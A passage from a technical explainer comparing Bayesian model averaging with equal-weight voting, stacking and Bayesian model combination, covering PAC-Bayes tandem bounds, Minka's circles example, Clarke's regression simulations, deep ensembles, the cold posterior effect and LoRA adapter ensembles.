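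But the guarantee depends on how fast $\eta$ grows with the number of examples $m$. The vote makes a prediction only when its margin exceeds a threshold that includes the term $\eta/8m$. Posterior weights under label noise correspond to $\eta = m\ln((1-e)/e)$, so at a noise rate of 0.2 this term stays at 0.17 however large the sample. The best classifiers predicting one label would then need an error rate at least 17 percentage points lower than the best predicting the other. If $\eta$ grows more slowly than $m$, the term shrinks to zero as $m$ increases.

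### Counting the errors that trees make together

Lorenzen and colleagues' explanation suggests choosing weights by how often pairs of trees are wrong at the same time. Masegosa and colleagues, in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020), called this rate the tandem loss. To see how it limits the vote's error, let $W$ be the share of the weight that is wrong on a given example. The vote can fail only if $W$ is at least one half, so that $4W^2$ is at least 1. The vote's error rate is therefore at most the average of $4W^2$. The average of $W^2$ is the probability that two trees, drawn independently by weight, are both wrong, so

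$$\text{error of the vote} \;\le\; 4 \sum_{h,h'} \rho(h)\,\rho(h')\,L(h,h'),$$

where $L(h,h')$ is the tandem loss of the pair. The simpler limit, twice the average error of the members, contains no information about pairs. If three classifiers err independently, with error rates of 19, 20 and 20 percent, the two limits give opposite advice:

| Weights | Twice the average error | Tandem limit | Actual error of the vote |
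|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 39.3% | 36.5% | 10.1% |
| All on the best | 38.0% | 76.0% | 19.0% |

Both limits are far above the actual errors, but only the tandem limit ranks the two choices correctly. When all members have error rate $p$ and every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the average tandem loss is $p^2 + p(1-p)\left[r + (1-r)/m\right]$, where $m$ is now the effective number of models. This is the earlier variance formula plus a constant, so the tandem limit is also lower when the weights are more spread out.

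Masegosa and colleagues tested both limits on standard forests of 100 fully grown trees. Minimising the simpler limit put all the weight on a few top trees. Minimising the tandem limit spread the weight over many trees, and the test error of the weighted vote was typically no worse than that of an equal vote. The tandem weights are clearly better than those from the simpler limit, but they give an analyst little reason to stop using equal votes.

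Estimating the tandem loss also requires more data than estimating individual errors, because how often two trees fail together on unseen data can only be measured on examples that neither was trained on. On average, these make up about 13.5 percent of the training set, or about 1,350 of 10,000 examples for each pair.

Follow-up work has mostly tightened the limits. The average of $4W^2$ can be large even when the vote almost never fails. For example, it is 16.6 percent for 100 independent classifiers that are each wrong 20 percent of the time. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) subtracts an offset from each classifier's error before multiplying the errors in pairs, and the best offset lowers the limit in this example to about 1.7 percent.

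*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives a version of the tandem limit that uses measured losses and holds for all weights at once. Its penalty for departing from the reference weights is twice $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)$, because each pair of models involves two draws. If the reference weights are equal, an equal vote has no penalty, and any other weighting must reduce the measured tandem loss by enough to offset its penalty to give a lower limit.

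## Averaging models or combining them: Minka's reply and its tests

Domingos blamed BMA's poor results on overfitting. In a two-page reply, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Minka wrote that the results were not surprising. He described BMA as "soft model selection", a way of picking one model while allowing for doubt about the pick, and said the mistake was to expect it to combine models. If he is right, BMA should do poorly where some combination of models comes closer to the truth than any single model, and well where one model is right.

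### One model for all the data

The difference shows up in the probability that each approach gives to the whole data set. For models without free parameters, the two expressions are

$$\text{BMA:}\;\; \sum_k p(M_k) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_k(y_i), \qquad \text{combination:}\;\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i).$$

BMA assumes that one model generated every observation, whereas the combination assumes that a model is drawn afresh for each observation. A BMA weight of 0.7 therefore means a 70 percent chance that the model generated all the data, not that it generated 70 percent of them. More data reduce the doubt about which model it was, so one model's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0. Minka compares this to the posterior for the mean of a normal distribution, which narrows around the sample mean as observations accumulate.

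In the earlier two-normal example, a coin toss picks the mean for each observation, so the data follow the combination formula. No choice of weights lets BMA represent this process, because the process is not one of the possibilities to which BMA assigns weight.

Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, make the same point by comparing what each method maximises. They show that updating BMA's weights one observation at a time is a known optimisation algorithm for maximising $\sum_k w_k \log p_k(y)$ summed over the data. This is a weighted average of the models' own log scores, so it is highest when all the weight is on the best model. Stacking instead maximises $\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y)$, the log score of the combined forecast, which can be highest when the weight is split between models. In the two-normal example, each model alone scores −5.42 per observation, so the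 BMA objective is −5.42 whatever the weights are. The stacking objective is at least −2.11 at equal weights.

BMA is very good at finding the best single model. Waxman and colleagues show that its total log score trails the best model's by exactly the logarithm of that model's posterior weight divided by its prior weight. For the coin that landed heads four times, this gap is ln(0.762/0.5) = 0.42, as found earlier.

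### Three circles and a vote that is always right

Minka's example is a classification problem in the plane. Three circles overlap, and a point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them and to class "x" otherwise. The model list contains three classifiers, one per circle, each of which labels points inside its circle "o" and the rest "x".

All three classifiers are right about a point that is inside no circle or inside all three. If a point is inside exactly one circle, only that circle's classifier is wrong, and if it is inside exactly two, only the third circle's classifier is wrong. At most one classifier is wrong at any point, so an equal vote is right everywhere.

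In Minka's figure, the circles are not quite symmetric, and the top one is slightly more accurate than the others. As the training set grows from 0 to 100 points, BMA shifts its weight to that circle, and BMA's accuracy on a fixed test set falls.

Under the label-noise formula, a lead of one correct answer is enough for a single classifier to decide every vote. Suppose each circle's classifier is wrong on exactly 20 percent of points and the noise rate is 0.2, so each extra correct answer multiplies a classifier's weight by 4. If one classifier leads both others by at least one correct answer, its weight is at least four times each of theirs, or two-thirds of the total. It then decides every vote, and accuracy drops to 80 percent. If two classifiers tie for the lead, none has a majority, any two outvote the third, and the vote is still perfect. BMA's expected accuracy therefore depends on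 the chance of a tie for the lead, which shrinks as the sample grows.

| Training points | Chance that one classifier leads alone | BMA accuracy | Equal-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 24% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 86% | 100% |
| 100 | 91% | 82% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 81% | 100% |

Minka says the decline occurs however similar the error rates are, as long as they differ. In this calculation the error rates are equal, and BMA still gets worse with more data, because one model fits the data better by chance and BMA favors it.

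The note proposes keeping Bayes' rule but making the candidates weighted combinations of the circles. The equal vote is then a candidate, and the posterior settles on it and on weightings close enough to give the same predictions, because only these never err.

### Overfitting, variance and representation

There are now three explanations for BMA's losses, and they make different predictions.

If overfitting is the cause, the favoured model did well on the training data by luck and does worse on new data. The loss should then shrink with larger samples, and weights computed on unseen data should help. But overfitting can't be the only cause, because nobody fitted the circles to the data, and in Minka's version the favoured circle really is the most accurate one.

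BMA can predict worse because it loses variance reduction, even if the truth has the same form as the candidate models. This loss should shrink with more data, because each model's random error shrinks. Breiman's bagged trees fit this account well, but the circles do not, because their errors would be the same with any training sample.

Under the representation account, which is Minka's explanation, some combination of models expresses a pattern that no single model on the list can. More data do not help, and they make things worse while the weights are still concentrating. Minka credits this explanation to Domingos (1997), which tested why bagging works, and reads that paper as showing that combining models enriches the set of hypotheses.

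A single decision tree with enough splits can, however, give the same answers as a vote among trees, because the vote gives one answer in each box-shaped region of the attribute space. Domingos's experiment, in which one larger rule set recovered about 60 percent of bagging's gain, is consistent with this. The set of all possible trees therefore includes a tree equivalent to the vote, even though a list of 25 particular trees does not. A Bayesian who averaged over every tree would include that tree, which may be part of why Buntine's averages did well.

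In the slides for their 2011 talk, Monteith and colleagues divide the theories of why ensembles work a little differently, into uncertainty about which model is correct, a richer set of hypotheses, and a preference for hypotheses that overfit less. They argue that if uncertainty were the only reason, BMA would be the best possible ensemble. It was not the best in the experiments, so at least one of the other reasons must matter.

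### Clarke's three regressions

A direct test of Minka's claim needs cases in which the experimenter knows how far the truth is from the list. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, set up such cases using linear regressions with 11 uncorrelated predictors, $X_1$ to $X_{11}$. The list has three models, which use $X_1$ to $X_3$, $X_4$ to $X_6$, and $X_7$ to $X_9$. Clarke simulated 100 observations from each of four true processes, with every true coefficient equal to 1 and a noise variance of 1.

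The competing methods were BMA, stacking, and the single most probable model. Stacking chooses the weights that best predict left-out data. The table gives the risk, the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. With uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, this also measures prediction error on new cases.

| Process | Predictors in the true process | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model |
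|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| B | $X_1, X_2, X_4, X_7$ | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | $X_1, X_2, X_4, X_{10}$ | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| D | $X_1, X_2, X_{10}, X_{11}$ | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

(These figures cannot be plain sums of squared coefficient errors, since such a sum could not fall below 2 in process D, where two true predictors are in no model. They still allow comparisons within the table.)

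In process A, the true model is among the candidates, and BMA beats stacking. In B and C, the true model is not among the candidates, but some of them contain parts of it, and stacking wins clearly. In D, the true model is also missing from the candidates, but BMA wins slightly.

A large-sample calculation explains the pattern, including D. With plenty of data, each model estimates a coefficient of 1 for every true predictor it contains and 0 for its other predictors. If the models have weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$, the averaged coefficient on $X_1$ is $w_1$, the one on $X_4$ in process B is $w_2$, and so on. The squared error in process B is then

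$$2(1-w_1)^2 + (1-w_2)^2 + (1-w_3)^2 .$$

The same reasoning gives the squared errors for the other processes.

| Process | All weight on the first model | Equal weights | Best weights that sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.60 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| D | 2.00 | 2.89 | 2.00 |

BMA ends up putting nearly all its weight on the first model, so that model's column shows roughly how BMA performs. In process B, the first model leaves a residual variance of 3 and the others leave 4, so after 100 observations its odds against either rival are typically about (4/3)⁵⁰, or nearly two million to one. The first model misses two true predictors in each of B, C and D, which is why BMA's risk hardly changes among them. The best weights in B are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In C, they are 1, 1 and −1, because the third model contributes nothing there and a negative weight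 on it does no harm. Clarke's simpler forms of stacking allow negative weights, without which the best figure in C would be 1.67.

In process D, the missing predictors are in no model and are uncorrelated with all the predictors that are. No weights can recover their effect, so they act as extra noise. The rest of the true model depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the first model alone gives the best predictions available from the list. BMA quickly converges on that model, while stacking has to estimate weights from noisy data, and the estimation error makes its predictions worse. So for BMA to lose, the true model must be missing from the list, and some combination of the listed models must also predict better than the best single one.

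In this calculation, the plain average beats BMA only in process B, and by less than the best weights do. Minka's argument shows that some combination can beat the best single model, but the equal vote did so in the circles example because of how the circles were arranged. It need not do so for a list of regressions with different predictors.

Clarke then varied how wrong the list was. When the list included the true process, a sum of three predictors, BMA had a risk of 0.043 and four versions of stacking had risks from 0.045 to 0.41. Changing the exponents on the three predictors in the true process from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.8 and 1.2 took it off the list, and BMA's risk rose to 6.25. The version of stacking that had done worst in the first test now did best, with a risk of 4.53, and the other three had risks between 6.03 and 6.25.

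Another set of simulations used every subset of four predictors as the model list and added one term that no model contained, scaled to the same variance as the others. When the extra term was a signed square root, the risk of that same version of stacking was 2.4 times BMA's if the term's coefficient was in the smallest tenth and 0.71 times BMA's if it was in the largest. The two had equal risk near the middle of the range. When the extra term was a square, BMA did at least as well as stacking throughout. Clarke concluded that the direction of the error matters as well as its size, but stressed that the examples were narrow because the predictors, coefficients and noise all had similar variability and the predictors were uncorrelated. Reducing the noise tended to favour stacking, because the models' bias then made up a larger share of the error.

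Waxman and colleagues more recently compared BMA and stacking using 15 regression models and 15 weak predictors. In one setting, each model has a single predictor, so none is true and good forecasts depend on combining them. In the other, model $k$ contains the first $k$ predictors, so the last model is the true one. They set the models' priors using 1,000 observations and then updated the weights over 5,000 more. Stacking scored far higher than BMA when no model was true. When one was, BMA scored best and stacking was close behind, and stacking's weights also concentrated.

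That setting is about as favourable to combination as possible. On real financial data with 100 models, the median log score was 3.46 for the better stacking algorithms, 3.44 for BMA, and only 3.31 for another stacking algorithm.

### Bayesian model combination on 50 data sets

Minka proposed changing the list of candidates but reported no experiment on real data. Monteith and colleagues ran one. They called the method Bayesian model combination (BMC), which is Bayesian averaging where each candidate is a vector of weights for a fixed set of models.

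They trained ten decision trees on resampled data, as in bagging, using Weka's version of C4.5. Each tree could have a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, weight vectors. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Scale each vector so that its weights sum to one, and give every vector the same prior probability.
2. For each vector, average the ten trees' class probabilities with those weights, and count how many training examples the combination gets right.
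3. Turn the count into a posterior probability with the label-noise formula.
4. Average the forecasts of all the combinations, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

BMC uses the same formula that makes BMA's weights concentrate, so one weight vector can take nearly all the posterior probability. But no vector on this grid gives a tree more than a quarter of the weight, and the effective number of trees is at least 7.5 for every vector. BMC therefore still forecasts with an average of trees even if all the posterior probability falls on one vector.

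A variant draws the weight vectors at random instead of from a grid. It starts with a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over weights that sum to one) that favors no tree. It then draws three vectors, shifts the distribution towards the most probable one, and repeats until it has considered 59,049 vectors.

Monteith and colleagues compared these with a single tree, bagging, boosting and BMA. BMA used the same ten trees as bagging and BMC. They measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation on 50 data sets from the public UCI repository.

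| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single tree | 82.37% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
| BMA | 81.64% |
| BMC, grid | 83.93% |
| BMC, Dirichlet | 84.02% |

Minka's argument predicts this order. BMA and BMC use the same trees, training data and likelihood formula, so they should differ only in their lists of candidates.

The case against BMA looks stronger in the averages than in the individual tables. Bagging beat BMA on 23 tables, lost on 9 and tied on 18. Two of the tables, bupa and liver-disorders, are the same data under two names, so the corrected count is 22 wins to 9 losses. If the methods were equally likely to win each untied comparison, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time.

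Three datasets, yeast, cmc and lenses, account for about 85 percent of the difference in average accuracy between bagging and BMA. Without them, bagging leads by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.15. Lenses has only 24 records, so its 8.3-point gap amounts to two records. On yeast, BMA scored 31.2 percent, bagging 60.0 and a single tree 56.0.

Concentration of weight on one tree cannot explain the yeast figure, because BMA would then score about as well as a single tree. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the table has 1,484 records, and 463 belong to the most common class. A classifier that always predicted that class would score exactly 31.2 percent. A possible cause is numerical underflow. A tree that gets 70 percent of about 1,336 training records right has a likelihood near 10⁻³⁵⁴, which is smaller than the smallest positive number in double-precision arithmetic. If all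 ten weights round to zero, none of the trees' votes count. Whatever the cause, the yeast result probably reflects a fault in the calculation. BMA also scored 10 points below a single tree on cmc.

The 18 ties between bagging and BMA are also odd. On the sonar data, both scored 77.40 percent while a single tree scored 71.15. On primary-tumor, both scored 45.13 and a single tree scored 39.82. If one tree had held nearly all of BMA's weight, BMA's accuracy would rarely have matched that of bagging's equal vote to two decimals. The weights were probably not very uneven on those datasets, so the ties offer little evidence about weight concentration.

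BMC's lead over BMA is more robust, at 1.1 points without the three tables. Grid BMC also beat bagging on 32 tables and lost on 13. But some of its gains are implausibly large for this method. On the autos data, bagging scored 69.8 percent and grid BMC 84.4, a difference of 30 cars out of 205. Both combine the same ten trees, and every weight vector on the grid is fairly close to equal weights. Such small changes in the weights can flip close votes, but a net gain of 30 cars is hard to believe. The two runs may have differed in something besides the weights.

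Monteith and colleagues also ranked the methods on each table and tested the differences in average rank. A difference had to exceed 0.87 to be significant at the 5 percent level after correcting for multiple comparisons.

| BMC's lead in average rank over | Grid | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Bagging | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Boosting | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| BMA | 1.25 | 1.31 |

Grid BMC was significantly better than BMA and a single tree, but not bagging. The Dirichlet version only just reached the significance threshold against bagging. Neither version came close to it against boosting, although the paper says that even the simplest form of BMC outperforms both bagging and boosting. Bagging's lead over BMA, the difference between their rows, is 0.44, about half the threshold.

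### A task built for BMA

The same paper also tests the opposite case, in which choosing one model is the right strategy. The test uses a CMAC, a simple neural network that covers the input space with overlapping layers of tiles, five in this case. Each tile stores a number, and the network's output at a point is the sum of the numbers on the tiles that contain it. Monteith and colleagues treated each layer as a model to combine.

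The target function was −1 to the left of a vertical line and +1 to the right. The line was placed along a tile edge of one layer, so only that layer could reproduce the function exactly. BMA had an error of 0.006 and bagging 0.071. Bagging weighted the layers equally, so four-fifths of its forecast came from layers that could not represent the boundary. Ordinary training of the network, without averaging, had an error of 0.005, so BMA roughly matched what the network could already do.

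| Task | BMA | Bagging | Ordinary training | Bayesian CMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line, built for BMA | 0.006 | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Smooth wave | 0.270 | 0.109 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Step with a curved edge | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Longley | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Gascon | 0.134 | 0.135 | 0.140 | 0.041 |
| Elusage | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.035 |

Across the six tasks, bagging won two, BMA won two, and they tied on two. The smooth wave favoured bagging most, but both methods did much worse there than ordinary training. A CMAC represents such a function as the sum of its layers, and a layer trained separately to fit the whole function is poorly suited to being one term in that sum.

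The Bayesian CMAC in the last column had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on every task. It keeps equal weights on the layers and applies Bayes' rule to the numbers on all the tiles at once, so each layer learns to correct the errors the others leave.

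## Neural networks: equal weights over separate training runs

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several copies of one neural network, giving each copy equal weight. The copies share an architecture and a training set but start from different random parameter values, so training leads each to a different solution. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and it soon became a standard way to improve the accuracy and predicted probabilities of neural networks. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) applied deep ensembles to the El Niño cycle, where they again outperformed single networks.

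Part of the benefit is that disagreement among the copies widens the forecast. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the variance of an averaged numerical forecast as the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two networks forecast 0 and 2, each with variance 1, the equal-weight average has mean 1 and variance 2. If one network had all the weight, the variance would be 1 regardless of the other's forecast.

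### A continuous list of models

In a Bayesian treatment, every setting of the network's parameters $\theta$ is a candidate model. The list is continuous, so the sum in the BMA formula becomes an integral over the posterior:

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta .$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a modern network, so the usual approximation draws networks from the posterior and averages them equally. As with Buntine's random trees, the posterior already determines how likely each network is to be drawn, so an equal-weight average can itself estimate BMA.

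Deep ensembles instead train each network to a peak of the posterior density. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) points out that weighting the networks equally then assumes that all the peaks are equally probable, although their probabilities may differ greatly.

Weighting each network by its likelihood would not fix this. With 50,000 training examples, a network whose training loss is lower by 0.001 nats per example would get $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the other's weight. But the posterior probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. If the region around the better-fitting network were 0.1 percent narrower along each of 100,000 parameters, its volume would be smaller by a factor of about $e^{100}$, and the other network's region would hold far more of the posterior.

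### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that deep ensembles are a form of BMA and often approximate it better than methods presented as Bayesian. Those methods typically describe the posterior around a single solution, where the networks make nearly the same predictions. Extra samples from that region therefore add little to the estimate of the BMA integral, whereas a network from a separate training run adds different predictions.

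One experiment used a small regression problem whose correct answer could be approximated with 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges on the true posterior if run for long enough. An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks came closer to that answer than variational inference, which here fitted a simple distribution around one solution. The variational forecast was extremely overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it barely helped.

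Wilson and Izmailov accept Minka's distinction between averaging and combining. They say that a deep ensemble, like BMA, will collapse onto one hypothesis as data accumulate. They argue that this will often be desirable because a large network can represent so many explanations. That argument holds only if a single network can come close to the truth.

*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) starts from the case where no single network matches the true data distribution. Let $L(\theta)$ be the expected log loss (the negative log score) of the network with parameters $\theta$, and let $\rho$ be any set of weights over networks. The Bayesian posterior minimises an upper bound on the networks' average loss, $\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(\theta)]$. Minimising the average loss is a different goal from minimising the loss of the averaged forecast, as in Waxman and colleagues' comparison of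 BMA with stacking. Masegosa proves that the two goals share a solution only if no weighted average of the networks predicts better than the best single network.

Masegosa then derives a tighter limit that rewards disagreement:

$$\text{loss of the average} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\rho[L(\theta)] - V(\rho), \qquad V(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\rho\, p(\tilde y \mid \theta)}{2 \max_\theta p(\tilde y \mid \theta)^2}\right].$$

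In the earlier two-normal example, the limit is 5.42 nats with all the weight on one model and 5.30 with equal weights. The limit is loose, since the actual loss under equal weights is at most 2.11 nats, but it is lower for the better choice.

Masegosa trained small networks with 20 hidden units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The members of each ensemble started from the same parameter values and saw the same data in the same order, so only the reward for disagreement could make them differ. These ensembles had a lower log loss than a single network. Masegosa hypothesizes that random starting points have the same effect as this reward in an ordinary deep ensemble. The variational versions were less successful, and none beat a single network at classifying CIFAR-10.

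*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) offers a third explanation. If the prior is chosen to maximize the marginal likelihood, it puts all its probability on the parameter settings that fit the training data best, and a deep ensemble finds several of these. Because they all fit equally well, the posterior equals the prior. Any weights on those networks give the same marginal likelihood, so equal weights are one valid choice among many.

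Wilson and Izmailov's account implies that a more exact approximation of the posterior should predict at least as well as a deep ensemble. On Masegosa's account, even the exact posterior can be the wrong distribution to average over. Testing these accounts requires good samples from the posterior.

### Sharper posteriors that predict better

If the posterior's fault were simply that it concentrates too much, spreading it out should improve its forecasts. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They raised the posterior to a power set by a temperature $T$:

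$$p_T(\theta \mid y) \propto \big[\,p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\,\big]^{1/T} .$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$. A lower temperature sharpens the posterior, as though each observation had occurred $1/T$ times. At $T = 0.1$, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 count as 500,000.

Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of a 20-layer image network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and a text network on film reviews from IMDB. At temperature $T = 1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss both improved significantly below $T = 0.1$, and on the reviews the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. They called this the cold posterior effect, and it has since appeared outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tests a Bayesian method for learning to play simple video games and reports that lower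 temperatures went with better scores over 50 random seeds.

A posterior over many parameters can spread very thinly, which helps explain the effect. For a bell-shaped posterior over $d$ parameters, the log density at a typical sample drawn at temperature $T$ is about $dT/2$ below the peak. With 100,000 parameters and 50,000 images, the shortfall is 1 nat per image at $T = 1$ and 0.1 at $T = 0.1$, divided between a worse fit and a lower prior density. Real posteriors are not bell-shaped, but the example shows how networks sampled correctly from a posterior can be mediocre.

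A cold posterior still averages many networks. On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues gave equal weight to 27 networks from one long run, and at $T = 10^{-4}$ their average beat the single network. Their sampler approaches ordinary training as the temperature approaches zero, so this was close to an equal-weight average of trained networks. Cooling helped by improving the individual networks.

Researchers have blamed every part of the Bayesian calculation:

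- **The sampler.** Wenzel and colleagues found that their sampler agreed with HMC on small networks where $T = 1$ was optimal by construction. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect either.
- **The prior.** Under the usual normal prior, a typical ResNet-20 assigns most images to the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, which was stronger in larger networks.
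- **Label noise.** Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors expect far more label noise than carefully labelled data sets contain. Cooling may then express the analyst's real belief that relabelling the same images would teach us little.
- **The likelihood.** *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) points to the way people build data sets. If an image enters only when three labellers agree, the probability of the recorded label is $p^3$ and not $p$, so each label should count three times.
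- **Data augmentation.** Training on flipped and shifted copies of each image gives the network more data than the likelihood formula counts.

The effect is also evidence that Masegosa's argument is not a full explanation. If the posterior gave too little weight to diversity, spreading it out should have improved predictions, but here concentrating it did. Wenzel and colleagues thought Masegosa's alternative might be a better target than the Bayesian posterior, but that it did not fully explain cold posteriors.

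### A nearly exact posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on the full training data, using 512 of Google's AI processors. They wanted to learn how the real posterior behaves, not to propose a practical method. Their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training over the data and produced 720 sampled networks.

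At $T = 1$, the average of the samples had higher accuracy and a better log score than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the film reviews, $T = 1$ had the best accuracy and log score of the temperatures tested. Rerunning Wenzel and colleagues' code without data augmentation removed the cold posterior effect. But augmentation cannot explain their earlier result on film reviews, because that model did not use it. The two studies used different samplers and priors on the film reviews, so the cause of their disagreement is unclear.

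These results favour Wilson and Izmailov's account on test data that resemble the training data. On photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions, however, the HMC average was the worst method tested, and at high levels of corruption even a single ordinary network beat it. Lowering the temperature improved its predictions considerably. The corrupted images come from a different process than the training data, so the optimality result for BMA does not apply to them.

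Izmailov and colleagues also found that deep ensembles' forecasts were closer to HMC's than variational inference's were, as Wilson and Izmailov had argued, but still clearly different from HMC's.

The latest evidence suggests that the approximation method may be a main cause of the cold posterior effect. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Variational methods showed a strong cold posterior effect and scored worst even at their best temperatures. Methods that train several networks together and push them apart were much less sensitive to temperature and often matched or beat ordinary training. Which of four priors they used made little difference. Cheng and colleagues tuned each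 method on a small budget and by accuracy alone, which may have hurt the methods whose strength is the quality of their predicted probabilities. They also cite a 2022 study by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted under a proper Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

### Likelihood weights on fine-tuned language models

Most of this work averages its networks equally. Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) directly compared equal weights with likelihood weights in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7.65 billion parameters, on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. They trained several adapters separately, then learned a curve through parameter space that joined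 them. The members of the average were points along this curve, with 25 points used for one curve through five adapters.

Each point's weight was $p(y \mid \theta)^{1/T}$, computed on the training data. At $T = 1$, the forecasts were only as good as those of a single fine-tuned model. Equal weights, the limit as $T$ grows, consistently gave better log scores and accuracy across five data sets.

A higher temperature helped in Dold and colleagues' experiment, whereas a lower one helps in cold posterior experiments, because $T$ controls different things in the two cases. In the cold posterior experiments, $T$ determines which networks enter an equal-weight average, and lowering it improves those networks. In Dold and colleagues' experiment, training has already produced good networks and $T$ determines how unequally to weight them, so lowering it only discards some of them.

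Dold and colleagues attribute the failure of likelihood weights to double counting, since the training data had already shaped the curve. The same objection applies to Domingos's weights, and it makes the comparison limited evidence about weights from a proper marginal likelihood.

They also compared equal-weight ensembles of separately trained adapters, without the curve, against a single adapter and against BLoB, a variational method that spreads its probability around one solution. The table gives average accuracies in percent, with log scores in brackets.

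| Data set | Single adapter | 3 adapters, equal weights | 9 adapters, equal weights | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 88.9 (−0.393) | 89.7 (−0.313) | 90.2 (−0.287) | 90.7 (−0.278) |
| ARC-Easy | 96.2 (−0.131) | 96.4 (−0.108) | 97.0 (−0.098) | 96.5 (−0.095) |
| OpenBookQA | 91.0 (−0.258) | 92.0 (−0.225) | 92.3 (−0.218) | 91.7 (−0.201) |
| WinoGrande, medium | 82.0 (−0.432) | 83.5 (−0.384) | 83.8 (−0.373) | 82.8 (−0.377) |
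| WinoGrande, small | 77.9 (−0.583) | 78.7 (−0.520) | 79.7 (−0.493) | 78.8 (−0.485) |
| BoolQ | 89.2 (−0.273) | 89.5 (−0.259) | 89.7 (−0.253) | 89.1 (−0.225) |

Nine adapters were more accurate than one on every data set, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and most of the improvement in log score came from the first three. BLoB had a better log score than nine adapters on five of the six data sets, though the gap clearly exceeded the variation between runs only on BoolQ. Wilson and Izmailov's claim that separate solutions approximate the Bayesian average better than one solution therefore doesn't clearly hold for fine-tuning. All the adapters modify the same frozen model, which may limit how much they differ.

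Large Language Bayes, a recent method, uses a language model to write many candidate probability models from a description of a problem, then weights them by marginal likelihood. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) notes that this weighting relies on the usual assumption that one of the candidates is adequate.

Methods labeled "BMA" can also use weights that do not measure how well each model fits the data. *ANCHOR* (2026), a system for estimating probabilities with language models, combines two models' estimates for a pair of outcomes. Its fixed-weight version uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with Qwen2.5-32B and equal weights with the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Its BMA version approximates each model's marginal likelihood by multiplying the probabilities the model gives the two outcomes. If no other outcome is possible, that product is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is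 the model's probability for one of the outcomes, and it is largest when $p$ is one half. A model that answers 50 percent then gets 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 74 percent, of the weight against a model that answers 90 percent, regardless of which has been more accurate.

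## Choosing weights by predictive performance

An analyst who only needs a good forecast can ignore the models' posterior probabilities and choose the weights that make the combined forecast score best on observations not used to fit the models. Stacking, which beat BMA in two of Clarke's four regressions, works this way. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for point forecasts, and Yao and colleagues extended it to full probability forecasts.

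### Stacking step by step

1. Fit a model to the data with one observation $y_i$ left out, and record the probability that the model then gives to $y_i$. This is the leave-one-out predictive density, $p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$.
2. Repeat this for every observation and every model.
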